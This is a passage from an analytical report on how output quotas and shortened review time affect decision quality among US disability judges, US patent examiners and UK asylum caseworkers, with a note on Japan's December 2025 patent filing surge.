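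To estimate how many grants were wrong, the auditors assumed that about 27% of the returned cases would end in refusal or dismissal, as in an earlier review of the same judges. They also allowed for missing files. This gave 38 wrong grants out of 275, or 14%. Across all the grants by these judges, it implied about 24,900 wrong ones at a cost of $2 billion.

In a random review of grants from 2011, the quality staff returned 32% of those by the 44 judges and 17% of those by all judges. The 44 judges' grants were therefore less well supported than average. But the auditors had selected these judges for granting often as well as for working fast, so the difference could reflect haste, generosity or both.

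GAO's 2017 audit analysed about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015, holding constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and many other factors. Neither the number of cases a judge finished nor the size of the office's backlog was meaningfully associated with the chance that a claimant was granted benefits.

This counts against the judges' argument, but the analysis left out grants made without a hearing, which are the quickest. It also compared judges who all worked under the same target, so it could not detect a shift that affected all of them.

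Trends over time do not support the argument either. In GAO's data, the average grant rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015, while the target stayed the same. Output per judge also fell, which would fit the idea that judges refuse more claims when they have more time. But the inspector general suggested the reverse, that refusals slowed judges down. SSA had also changed its training and begun to review grants.

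Later figures weaken the argument further. The average number of dispositions per judge, counting part-time judges, fell from 385 in 2016 to 301 in 2023. If the pressure had been leading judges to grant more claims, the grant rate should have fallen as the pressure eased. It was 55% in 2016 and 57% in 2023, though longer files may have used up much of the extra time judges had for each case.

In 2023, judges who granted benefits more often did not consistently decide more cases. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) compares the 12 judges who granted benefits most often and the 12 who granted them least often with other judges in their offices. Of the 12 who granted least often, 11 decided fewer cases than their colleagues' average, as one would expect if refusals take longer. But 9 of the 12 who granted most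 often also decided fewer cases than their colleagues' average.

The quota may well have tipped some close cases towards a grant, especially before SSA began to review grants, but a large effect on the average judge now looks unlikely. Such an effect would also be hard to detect because judges differ so much in how often they grant claims. GAO estimated that a typical claim had a 42% chance of success before a judge near the strict end and an 88% chance before one near the lenient end. SSA generally assigns cases in rotation, so differences between the claims probably don't explain most of that gap.

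### The cap on cases per judge

In fiscal year 2010, individual judges issued between 1 and 3,620 dispositions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends*. The highest figure works out to half an hour per case. SSA had a minimum but no effective maximum.

In June 2011, weeks after the newspaper report on Huntington, the acting chief judge restricted how cases could be assigned and reassigned. The agency then introduced a throughput limit, which is a cap on how many items a person or office may handle in a period. From 2012, managers assigned no judge more than 1,200 new cases a year. They lowered the cap to 960 in 2013 and 840 in 2014. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, managers limited assignments to keep judges from deciding too many cases.

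| Cases a year | Where the number comes from | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Bottom of the target | 3.6 |
| 700 | Top of the target | 2.6 |
| 840 | Cap in 2014 | 2.1 |
| 960 | Cap in 2013 | 1.9 |
| 1,200 | Cap in 2012 | 1.5 |
| 3,620 | Highest individual output in 2010 | 0.5 |

The hours are again based on an 1,800-hour year. Even the tightest of these caps let a judge decide well over the target number of cases, so it restrained only the most extreme caseloads.

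The number of judges who were both very fast and very generous fell from 32 in 2009 to 7 in 2013. The cap probably helped, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the number was already falling before 2012. Of the 44 judges in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's 2014 audit, 18 had left the agency by that October. SSA had also begun checking randomly selected grants before paying them, and had built a system to flag judges with unusual patterns.

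From 2011 to 2016, pending cases rose from about 705,000 to more than 1.1 million, and the average wait for a decision rose from 426 to 543 days. Output fell from 2.42 to 1.90 dispositions per available judge per day. The cap is unlikely to have caused much of this, since 2.42 a day is only about 600 a year. In its 2017 audit of productivity, the SSA Office of the Inspector General instead blamed a shortage of support staff, longer files, the rise in refusals and a renewed focus on quality. Part of the longer wait therefore came from more careful review. One manager said the Huntington case had alarmed many judges, who then spent more time on the medical evidence.

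### Internal quality checks

A demanding target would be less risky if an agency could reliably catch the errors that speed causes. SSA ran several kinds of quality review, but it staffed them from the same pool it needed for the backlog.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) stopped publishing an accuracy measure for hearings in 2009, when it moved the judges who did those checks back to hearing cases. The Government Accountability Office found in a 2017 audit that SSA had again moved reviewers to other work in 2016. SSA twice suspended its regional checks of draft decisions so that staff could finish pending cases before new medical rules took effect. It also cut back a review of a national sample of decisions so that those reviewers could prepare the oldest cases for hearings. Spending on quality reviews fell from at least $23.7 million in 2015 to at least $11.7 million in 2016, just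 as the backlog passed a million cases.

Managers' formal instructions show a similar priority. Between 2007 and 2016, SSA issued judges about 1,330 written directives to improve their performance. About 95% concerned timeliness and about 2% concerned compliance with policy.

The Appeals Council kept reviewing judges' decisions, but it sees a skewed sample. In 2016 it reviewed more than 154,000 decisions and sent 13% back. Only about 2.6% of the requests it received concerned full or partial grants, so a judge could wrongly grant claims for years without the Council noticing.

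SSA also judges quality by the Council's "agree rate", the share of appealed decisions that the Council finds no reason to disturb. In 2023 most of the 24 judges with extreme grant rates had an agree rate above 70%, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General took as a sign that their decisions were generally accurate. Yet these judges granted between 6% and 95% of their cases, and in one office one judge granted 91% and another 21%. The high agree rates seem more likely to reflect how the Council reviews decisions. It checks whether enough evidence supports a decision, and in a close case enough evidence may support either outcome. Judges can therefore have a high agree rate even if many claimants get the wrong answer.

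A stronger test of internal review comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, its staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce how many decisions the higher court sent back.

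Random selection made this a natural experiment, because the checked and unchecked drafts should otherwise have been alike. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases. Checking had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board. The estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely.

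Ho and colleagues traced the failure to the programme's two purposes. The Board reported the share of drafts in which attorneys recorded no errors as its accuracy rate, so a stricter check would have improved decisions but lowered the rate. *New research finds flaws in veterans* (Medical Xpress, 2019) reports that the Board kept advertising 94% accuracy while it raised its output to 85,000 cases a year. David Ames, a co-author of the study, called the 94% figure "essentially arbitrary" and said the attorneys who produced it could have been working to reduce errors. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus, another co-author, add that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

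The comparison would not detect any extra care that judges took with all their drafts because they knew any of them might be checked. Still, the memos themselves seem to have achieved very little. Planting known errors in some drafts would have shown how many mistakes the attorneys were missing.

GAO later found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month for certain kinds of error, but had not fully assessed the causes of the common errors. SSA's reviews are designed differently from the Board's, and some return cases to the judge or reverse grants, so they may work better, but SSA had not evaluated whether they did.

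### The case for a quota

Slow decisions also harm people. Applicants for disability benefits have usually lost most of their earnings, and many are seriously ill. GAO reports that 1.3% of those who appealed a refusal between 2014 and 2019 went bankrupt before they received a final decision, and 1.2% of those who appealed between 2008 and 2019 died before they received one. At that death rate, about 13,000 of the 1.1 million people waiting at the end of 2016 would have died while waiting. Faster hearings would not have saved most of them, but those with valid claims would have had money for rent, food and treatment in their last months.

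When judges spend more time on each case, other claimants wait longer. SSA has about 1,000 full-time judges in a typical year. If each finished 400 cases instead of 500, every case would get 4.5 hours instead of 3.6, and 100,000 more people would be waiting at the end of the year. The extra 54 minutes per case would have to prevent many errors to justify that delay, and nobody has measured how many it would prevent.

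A numerical target is also one of the few tools SSA has for managing judges, whose performance it is not allowed to appraise. Without one, some judges might decide far fewer cases than their colleagues, and the claimants assigned to them would wait longer. SSA's guidance does require decisions to be legally sufficient, and judges know when they apply that the job involves a high volume of cases.

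The quota seems to have shortened queues only modestly, and less than extra staff and fewer claims did. Pending cases fell from over 1 million in 2016 to about 575,000 in 2019, after hearing requests dropped by 28% and dispositions rose by 22%. The quota was in force both when the backlog grew and when it shrank.

Other agencies manage without individual quotas. In 2021, neither the Board of Veterans' Appeals nor the judges who hear Medicare and Labor Department cases had individual output targets, although Medicare judges generally had a legal deadline of 90 days. The Labor Department considered individual targets unrealistic because its cases vary so much. Disability cases also vary, and a target that counts a thin file and a 3,000-page file equally gives judges a reason to resent the longer one.

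### Targets, staffing and AI tools since 2021

GAO recommended that SSA review the target regularly and find out whether it was reasonable. SSA agreed in general terms in 2021, but by August 2024 it had rejected regular reviews. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, SSA maintains that 500 to 700 cases a year is reasonable, even though no formal analysis supported the target at the start.

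The target currently has little force. In 2023, SSA did not enforce a minimum number of dispositions or a cap on assignments, and relied on benchmarks for how long each stage should take. Most judges had recently fallen short of 500 dispositions a year because there were too few hearings to schedule. At the 2023 average of 301 dispositions, a full-time judge would have about six hours per case.

Two changes in 2022 also eased the pressure. A new union contract stopped tying work from home to the number of hearings scheduled. A separate agreement limited how many potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, SSA could schedule for a judge in one day without the judge's approval. This limit is more precise than the old annual cap because it accounts for how much work a case involves.

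SSA officials have said that the target could become relevant again if the workload rises, and faster decisions on initial claims could add to that workload. According to agency figures in Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average time to decide an initial claim fell by 17% compared with 2024, and the backlog of initial claims fell by 23%. When staff decide claims faster, they also deny claims faster, and some of the people denied will ask for a hearing. The figures do not cover hearings, and they come from an agency under criticism. Associated Press' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) describes complaints about staffing cuts and long waits for help, along with the commissioner's reply that service is improving.

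SSA's software so far mainly handles text around the judge's decision. Since 2018 a program has scanned draft decisions for possible errors, and in 2020 another began flagging duplicate pages for staff to remove. GAO did not test whether either works. The agency is also expanding a network that can deliver structured medical records within seconds or minutes (Robles, 2026, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*). Structured records should be easier to search, but collecting records with less effort could make the files longer again.

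Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026) reports that SSA announced a new format in October 2026 for some hearing decisions that grant a claim in full. If the new format takes less work to write, it will save time on easy cases but widen the gap in effort between granting a claim and refusing one. Regular random checks of grants would then matter more.

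## Patent examiners given less time per application

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides a clearer test of what happens when reviewers get less time. Whenever it promotes patent examiners, it gives them fewer hours for the same kind of application, so researchers can compare each examiner's work before and after a promotion. As with disability claims, granting an application takes less work than refusing it.

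### How the office allots time

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define the legal right the applicant wants. It goes to a group of 8 to 15 examiners who specialise in one technology, and a supervisor assigns it to one of them, usually at random. The examiner searches for earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting the claims. The applicant can amend the claims or dispute the rejection, and the examiner then grants the patent or issues a final rejection. All of this takes an examiner 19 hours on average, according to Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

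In the study period, which ended in 2012, an examiner's hours per application depended on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cut the hours by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents had 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures were 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

The office enforced these hours as a quota, which it checked every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. In 80 hours spent entirely on compound tools, a GS-7 examiner would have had to finish about four applications and a GS-14 examiner nearly eight. The allotments had hardly changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours added for every application in 2010. One junior examiner told consultants working for the office, "I'm essentially fighting for my life," and the consultants reported that year that examiners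 consistently asked for more time.

### Why refusing takes longer

The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can give a reason to refuse. The examiner has to write an argument to refuse an application but can grant one with almost no explanation.

Obviousness is the most common argument for rejecting a claim, and it takes the longest to make. To reject a claim because the invention is not new, an examiner needs a single earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner has to find a document that covers part of the invention, fill in the rest from other documents or general knowledge in the field, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 72% of applications received at least one obviousness rejection and 56% received one for lack of novelty.

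A hurried examiner could write a vague rejection instead, so time pressure could also cause wrong refusals, not only wrong grants. Frakes and Wasserman think this is unlikely to happen often. Even a poor rejection takes longer to write than a grant, and the applicant will probably reply, which creates more work. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can appeal or file a follow-up application.

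### What happened after each promotion

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. Most earlier studies had looked only at granted patents, so they could not measure how often examiners refused applications. Frakes and Wasserman also used freedom of information requests to obtain staff lists showing the grades and experience of about 9,000 examiners.

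They then measured how each examiner's grant rate changed from one grade to the next, after removing changes that affected the whole office in a given year. This method compares examiners only with themselves, so an examiner who is always lenient does not distort the result. The main analysis covers 1.16 million applications, of which the office granted about 68%.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, controlling for years of experience |
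|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Roughly halving the time examiners had per application raised the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points. In each of 37 technology groups, grant rates rose as examiners were promoted, although in a few they dipped at first.

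Examiners' work changed in ways consistent with having too little time. Obviousness made up about 45% of rejections on average, but 5 percentage points less at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners also seem to have searched less. They found 55% of the prior art listed in the average granted patent, and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 after controlling for experience. This is a crude measure of searching, partly because it leaves out refused applications.

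These figures also give a rough idea of how quickly review weakens as time shrinks. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had had GS-7 hours, the office would have granted about 54% of applications and refused the other 46%. A rise of 18.6 points in grants would eliminate about two fifths of those refusals, and the smaller estimate would eliminate about a quarter. If all the lost refusals were deserved, the loss is close to that in the invented example at the start, where halving a reviewer's time reduces the share of errors caught from 80% to about 55%, a drop of just under a third.

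### Time, experience or status?

Promotion brings seniority, higher pay and more independence as well as fewer hours, and any of these could make an examiner more lenient.

Growing experience doesn't explain the jumps well. Examiners are promoted at different speeds, so the researchers could follow those who stayed at one grade for years. Their grant rates rose on promotion and eventually fell again if they stayed long enough. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, but a promotion then reduces the time they have to write them. The evidence is stronger for the senior grades, because only 16% of GS-7 examiners stayed at that grade for more than a year.

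Higher pay does not fit the pattern either, because examiners also get raises without changing grade, and grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises. The office also does not seem to have promoted examiners for granting more patents, since those who rose fastest tended to grant less. The researchers also checked whether senior examiners received different applications. The share already filed in Europe or Japan, which an examiner cannot influence, did not change meaningfully with grade.

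Looser supervision is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. Below GS-14, another examiner has to approve at least some of an examiner's decisions. Grant rates also rose at the early promotions, where the formal approval rules stayed the same, but supervisors may have relaxed informally. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were merely slacking would have had no particular reason to cut obviousness rejections while other kinds levelled off. This is not very convincing, because someone avoiding work would also drop the most laborious task first. Their stronger reply is that supervisors could have produced the same pattern only by relaxing at each promotion and then slowly tightening their checks over the following years, which seems unlikely.

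### Were the extra patents weaker?

To test whether senior examiners' higher grant rate meant worse decisions or just fewer refusals of good applications, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices apply similar standards but spend much more on each application. Both granted a patent in 44% of these cases. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted by both offices than patents from GS-7 examiners.

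That drop is an average over all the patents a GS-14 examiner issued, most of which the same examiner would also have granted at GS-7. On the larger estimate, the extra grants made up roughly a quarter of the total. If patents also filed abroad are similar to the others, the extra grants' success rate abroad would have to be nearly 30 points lower than that of the rest to pull the average down by 7 points. On the smaller estimate, the gap would be even wider.

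The comparison with foreign decisions makes it likely that many of the extra patents were mistakes. Foreign decisions are an imperfect benchmark, as the researchers acknowledge, because a refusal in Munich or Tokyo does not prove that a US patent is invalid. Huang's study of the appeals courts had no comparable outside check.

### Work that piles up at the deadline

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office*, confirmed that examiners complete a substantial share of their reviews at the end of the two-week and quarterly quota periods. If examiners put work off and then rush, some applications get much less scrutiny than the average of 19 hours per application implies. The bunching alone does not prove that they rush, because an examiner could also work steadily and submit the finished reviews together.

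In 2011 the patent office changed its performance incentives to reduce the bunching. NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* describes a later study in which Frakes and Wasserman examined the change using more than 7 million applications. The date a reviewer finishes an item is a poor guide to how long the reviewer spent on it.

### Would more hours pay for themselves?

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. That range is based on the larger estimates in the table. The estimates that control for experience would give a figure perhaps half as large.

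The extra hours have to come from somewhere. The researchers write the office's budget limit as

R ≥ a × h × x

where R is the budget, a is the hours per application, h is the cost of an hour and x is the number of applications the office processes. This is the condition V × L ≤ C in money instead of time. With a fixed budget, doubling a means halving x, and applications wait longer. Waiting delays useful inventions and leaves competitors unsure what they may make. One estimate that Frakes and Wasserman cite puts the cost to the world economy of an extra year's wait at nearly $12 billion.

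The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right to examine applications quickly, an idea he called "rational ignorance". Few patents lead to a lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to let courts examine those few closely than to examine every application thoroughly. The blog Written Description (2014) also noted that the cost of more scrutiny has to be weighed against its benefits.

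Frakes and Wasserman answer that lawsuits are rare but very expensive. In the 2017 study, they roughly calculated that savings on litigation alone would more than cover the extra salaries if every examiner had GS-7 hours. They developed the case in a later paper, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), that paper estimates that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

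The same article opposes the proposal, quoting a critic who argues that nobody could expect a perfect examination for $10,000 to $20,000 and that the procedures for challenging patents are rigged against their owners. This is a fair warning that some patents will fail in court however long an examiner spends on them. But the case for more hours depends on how many lawsuits an extra hour prevents, not on whether examination is perfect, and that number is the least certain in the calculation.

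The two researchers have since proposed a set of changes (The Hamilton Project, 2023). The patent office would give examiners more time, especially in the higher grades, and limit repeat applications for the same invention. It would also charge more for examination and nothing for issuing a patent, which would remove a financial reason to grant patents.

AI search tools might make up for some of the lost time without new staff. They would help most with finding documents, but an examiner who wants to reject a claim as obvious would still have to explain why someone would have combined those documents, and then deal with the applicant's reply. The benefit would disappear if the office cut the hours per application again because searches were faster.

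### The surge in Japan in December 2025

Applicants filed 82,188 patent applications in Japan in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November (30,507) or in December 2024 (about 30,600), according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The increase of more than 51,000 over the previous December accounts for all of the year's 16.8% growth in applications. Filings dropped to 20,776 in January 2026.

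Almost all the growth came from within Japan. The EU-Japan Centre reports that applications from abroad rose by only about 1,000 over the year, to 70,735.

The cause of the surge is uncertain. In March 2026 the trade publication Nikkei xTECH, which Naito cites, linked it to the use of AI to cut the cost of drafting. In June, Herrera and Criado (2026) wrote in *AI and the patent system* that there was still no convincing official explanation. AI drafting could well have made so many applications affordable, but it does not explain the timing. If thousands of companies had gradually adopted AI drafting tools, filings should have climbed over many months and stayed high. A single month's spike looks more like one or a few applicants filing in bulk. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so around June 2027 outsiders should be able to see who filed most of them.

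The surge in filings had not reached Japan's examiners by the end of 2025. The office examines an application only if someone requests it, and applicants have three years to do so. It received 19,914 requests in December, 6% more than a year earlier, and the total for 2025 fell slightly. In 2024 there were about three requests for every four applications. If the extra December filings lead to requests at the same rate, they will add about 38,000, or about two months' work at the current rate. The number could be much lower if many of those filings were speculative, because requesting an examination costs money.

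The Japan Patent Office's *JPO Status Report 2026* (2026) commits the office to an average total wait of no more than 14 months. If the requests arrive together and the office keeps to that limit without adding examiners, its examiners will have less time for each application. The American evidence suggests that they would then grant more patents that should have been refused.

Filings are also growing worldwide. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports a 6% rise to 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Japan's December surge alone could account for almost a quarter of that increase. It is unknown how much of the rest comes from AI drafting. The growth is also uneven. IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) counted 9% fewer US applications in 2025 than in 2024. If that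 count covers published applications, most of them were filed in 2023 and 2024, so it would not yet include any later surge in AI-drafted filings.

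## UK asylum decisions made faster to clear a backlog

The UK government created its own surge in asylum decisions by ordering staff to decide claims several times faster, whereas the surge facing Japan's patent examiners came from applicants. Much of the extra checking fell to a tribunal outside the department that gave the order, as it had fallen to the US appeals courts after 2002.

A decision maker at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews each person who claims asylum and then grants or refuses protection. Most people who are refused can appeal to a judge in the First-tier Tribunal, which the separate courts service runs. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Neal, 2024) reports that by February 2023 more than 139,000 people were waiting for a first decision, and hotels for asylum seekers cost over £6 million a day. David Neal was then the independent chief inspector of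 borders and immigration.

### The drive of 2023

In December 2022 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear the "legacy backlog" within a year. This backlog consisted of claims made before 28 June 2022, when a new asylum law took effect. He also promised to double the number of decision makers to 2,500 and to triple their output.

The Home Office measured output in "stages", where a stage was a completed interview or a completed decision. Monthly output rose from 4.2 stages per decision maker in December 2022 to 10 in October 2023, short of the target of 12. Assuming 20 working days a month, the time per stage fell from almost five days to two. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) reports that the Home Office made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022. It made nearly 76,000 in the second half of 2023, or about 12,700 a month.

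Some of the gain came from easy claims. People from five countries whose nationals succeeded at least 95% of the time could fill in a questionnaire, and many of them then needed no interview. The first version was available only on paper and in English, and applicants had 20 days to return it. More than 13,000 adults received asylum through streamlined processing. If full interviews would have led to refusal in one case in twenty, skipping them produced about 650 wrong grants. The true number is probably lower, because the department reserved the shortcut for claims that looked clearly well founded. The shortcut seems a sensible way to save reviewers' time for doubtful cases.

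Other claims still needed an interview. In March 2023 the department told staff to finish "straightforward" interviews within two hours, but staff told inspectors that in practice the limit applied to all interviews. Neal's team looked at 11 interviews held under the limit, and all of them had overrun.

To find enough staff, the department lowered its entry standards. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a later report from the same inspectorate, found that the department hired over 800 decision makers in about nine months without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write a decision. The department also split the nine-week training course so that newcomers could start work after learning either to interview or to decide. Technical specialists, who check and advise decision makers, normally reviewed all of a newcomer's work until they signed that person off. The number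 of good decisions needed for sign-off fell from five to three.

Planners assumed that a recruit needed seven months to become fully effective. The typical leaver in 2024–25 had stayed about 11 months, so the department got only about four months of full output from them.

Withdrawals probably took staff the least effort of any decision. If an applicant missed an interview or returned a form late, staff could treat the claim as withdrawn and count it as an outcome. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's Asylum Backlog* (2023) reports around 24,000 withdrawals in 2023, more than four times the number in 2022, and notes that many of these people later re-entered the system. An internal review in February 2023 found that staff handled 28 of 49 such withdrawals unsatisfactorily. In four cases, they sent the interview invitation and the letter about missing the interview on the same day. Even so,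 the department put only one withdrawn claim through its quality checks between November 2022 and October 2023.

In January 2024 the government announced that it had cleared the legacy backlog, when it had processed 96% of the claims and 3,900 remained. The Home Office maintains that it decided every "workable" case. *Backlog of asylum applications awaiting a decision dips below 100,000*, from the immigration law news service EIN, reports that the statistics regulator decided to look into the announcement.

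### What the internal checks found

Technical specialists and senior caseworkers score a random sample of decisions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 1 or 2: only minor errors, with more of them at 2.
- 3: at least one significant error, which weakens the reasoning.
- 4: at least one "fail" error, but the outcome is probably correct.
- 5: a fail error and an outcome that is probably wrong, or a fail error over a special policy such as safeguarding or security.

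Scores of 1 and 2 count as a pass, and the target is for 75% of decisions to pass.

The Home Office meant to sample 3.5% of decisions, but Neal found that it missed this target every month from November 2022 to September 2023. A senior manager put the rate that September at 1.67%. Another said they had paused sampling so that specialists could help new recruits. The hiring drive therefore occupied the people who would have measured its effect on quality, much as the US disability agency sent its reviewers back to work on the backlog. The Home Office later lowered the target to 2%.

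| Period | Decisions in inspectors' count | Passed, inspectors' count | Scored 5, inspectors' count | Passed, Home Office figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 7% | 52% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 7% | – |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 6% | 62% |

The pass rate was about half in 2023–24 and has recovered only partly since. The inspectors could not reconcile their figure of 54% with the Home Office's 62%, though some of the gap may arise because they counted only the core teams that decide adults' claims. The National Audit Office reports significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions for the year to May 2025, which implies a pass rate of 58%.

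It is harder to say how far quality fell. Between July 2019 and December 2020, the department met the 75% target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. But it changed its scoring method in October 2022, according to the blog post *A quick one from me on the stats*, so the older scores may not be comparable with later ones.

In early 2026 the Home Office began to publish all five scores, and it now describes every decision scored from 1 to 4 as correct. In *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister said that the department was reviewing its method and thresholds to provide greater transparency (Norris, 2026). The full breakdown is more informative than a single percentage, but the label "correct" is too generous. The department defines a fail error as one that means the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon", and about 18% of decisions in the latest period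 scored 4.

The technical specialists who check decisions may also be lenient. Senior caseworkers re-check some of the specialists' work, and in the year to October 2025 only 38% of the re-checked decisions passed. Separately, in August and September 2025, a central team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence. Both samples are small and may not be typical. As with US disability claims, appeals would not reveal wrong grants.

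### The queue moves to the tribunal

New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24. The first queue shrank while the second grew:

| | Cases awaiting a first decision | Open asylum appeals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | 97,787 (December 2023) | 27,000 (April 2024) | about 125,000 |
| Autumn 2025 | 58,500 (October) | nearly 70,000 (September) | about 128,000 |

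The figures for first decisions come from Tuckett, and those for appeals come from EIN's report on a parliamentary committee and from the Morning Star. Many of the people in the two rows are different, because new claims kept arriving. The Home Office had cut its own queue by 40%, but the total hardly changed.

Open asylum appeals rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026, according to the government's *How many people are in the UK asylum system*. The official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) attributes the steep rise in appeals from late 2023 to the Home Office's work on the legacy backlog. Its percentages imply that the tribunal received about 11,700 asylum appeals between April and June 2026 and closed about 8,800. The closed appeals had taken an average of 72 weeks.

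The tribunal received more appeals than it could hear and mainly let the queue grow. The National Audit Office found that a shortage of judges was the biggest limit on hearings. GMIAU's *Decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) explains that a 24-week timeframe has applied since 12 August 2026 to certain appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation. Unless the tribunal gains judges, other appellants will wait longer or judges will have less time for each case.

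Judges allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided between April and June 2026, the same share as between July and September 2025. This share doesn't show how often refusals fail, because many appeals end before a judge rules. Of the appeals that ended in the 2025 quarter, judges decided 49%, and one side or the other withdrew 37%. Judges therefore overturned about 19% of the refusals in all the appeals that ended. If the Home Office gave up the case in every withdrawal, about 56% of those refusals failed. The reasons for withdrawal are unpublished, so the true share could be anywhere between 19% and 56%.

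The blog post contrasts the 39% with the department's finding that only 6% of its decisions are probably wrong, and concludes that the department judges its own work badly. The comparison is too simple because the 6% covers grants as well as refusals, and people with stronger cases may be more likely to appeal. Judges may also see new evidence, and the National Audit Office points out that a long wait can change the result if the applicant builds a life in the UK or conditions at home change. Better evidence comes from a Home Office unit that reviews some refusals before the hearing. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% were wrong or partly flawed.

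### Speed, inexperience, law or nationality?

Several things changed at about the same time, which makes it hard to say why so many decisions failed the checks.

The evidence against speed is strongest for interviews. When the inspectorate reported in 2021, interviews had no time limit and 2.1% led to a second interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, that share was 17.7%. Inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to keep their answers short. An internal team had found the same thing in 2024, and staff blamed time pressure. In the inspectors' 2025 survey of 252 decision makers, 84% said senior managers put quantity first and 2% said they put quality first.

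Inexperience probably contributed as well. The National Audit Office concluded that some recruits were ill-suited to complex decisions and that this had reduced quality. In February 2025, poor technique in the first interview accounted for up to 75% of one common type of repeat interview. A new recruit could fail at a task that an experienced colleague would manage in the same two hours, so inexperience and the time limit compound each other. Comparing the scores of new and experienced staff under the same time limit would help to separate the two effects.

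Neither cause fully explains the problems, some of which began before the drive to clear the backlog. An internal review in August 2022 passed only 10 of 23 decisions on Afghan claims.

Changes in the law are a weaker explanation for the failed checks. Frequent new rules make mistakes more likely, but the legacy claims all predated the 2022 act. Legal changes did more to disrupt the flow of cases. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 stopped decisions for many people who had arrived irregularly since March 2023, and the department had to start on their claims when decisions resumed in July 2024. A refusal that was sound when it was made can also fail on appeal if the law or official country guidance changes before the hearing.

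The mix of nationalities mainly affects how many people the Home Office refuses. Early on, staff granted many of the easy claims, which left harder ones. Conditions abroad also changed. EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* reports that the grant rate for Syrians fell from 98% to 10%, and that the overall rate fell to 38%.

Even so, refusals rose in 2025 more because of the number of decisions than because of the falling grant rate. Refusals went from 46,000 in 2024 to about 80,000, while the grant rate fell from 47% to 42%. At the 2024 grant rate, the decisions made in 2025 would have produced about 73,000 refusals, so roughly four fifths of the increase came from making more decisions. The appeals queue would have grown even if every refusal had been sound.

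### The department's defence

The Home Office disputes some of the inspectors' findings. It says interviews averaged two hours and one minute in the six months to November 2025, and that since November 2024 staff have been able to take up to three hours where necessary. It also says fewer staff now leave than in 2021. It has returned to stricter recruitment, and in March 2025 it began a quality improvement plan with coaching and more analysis of appeals. One senior manager argued that shorter interviews spare people from reliving traumatic events for longer than necessary.

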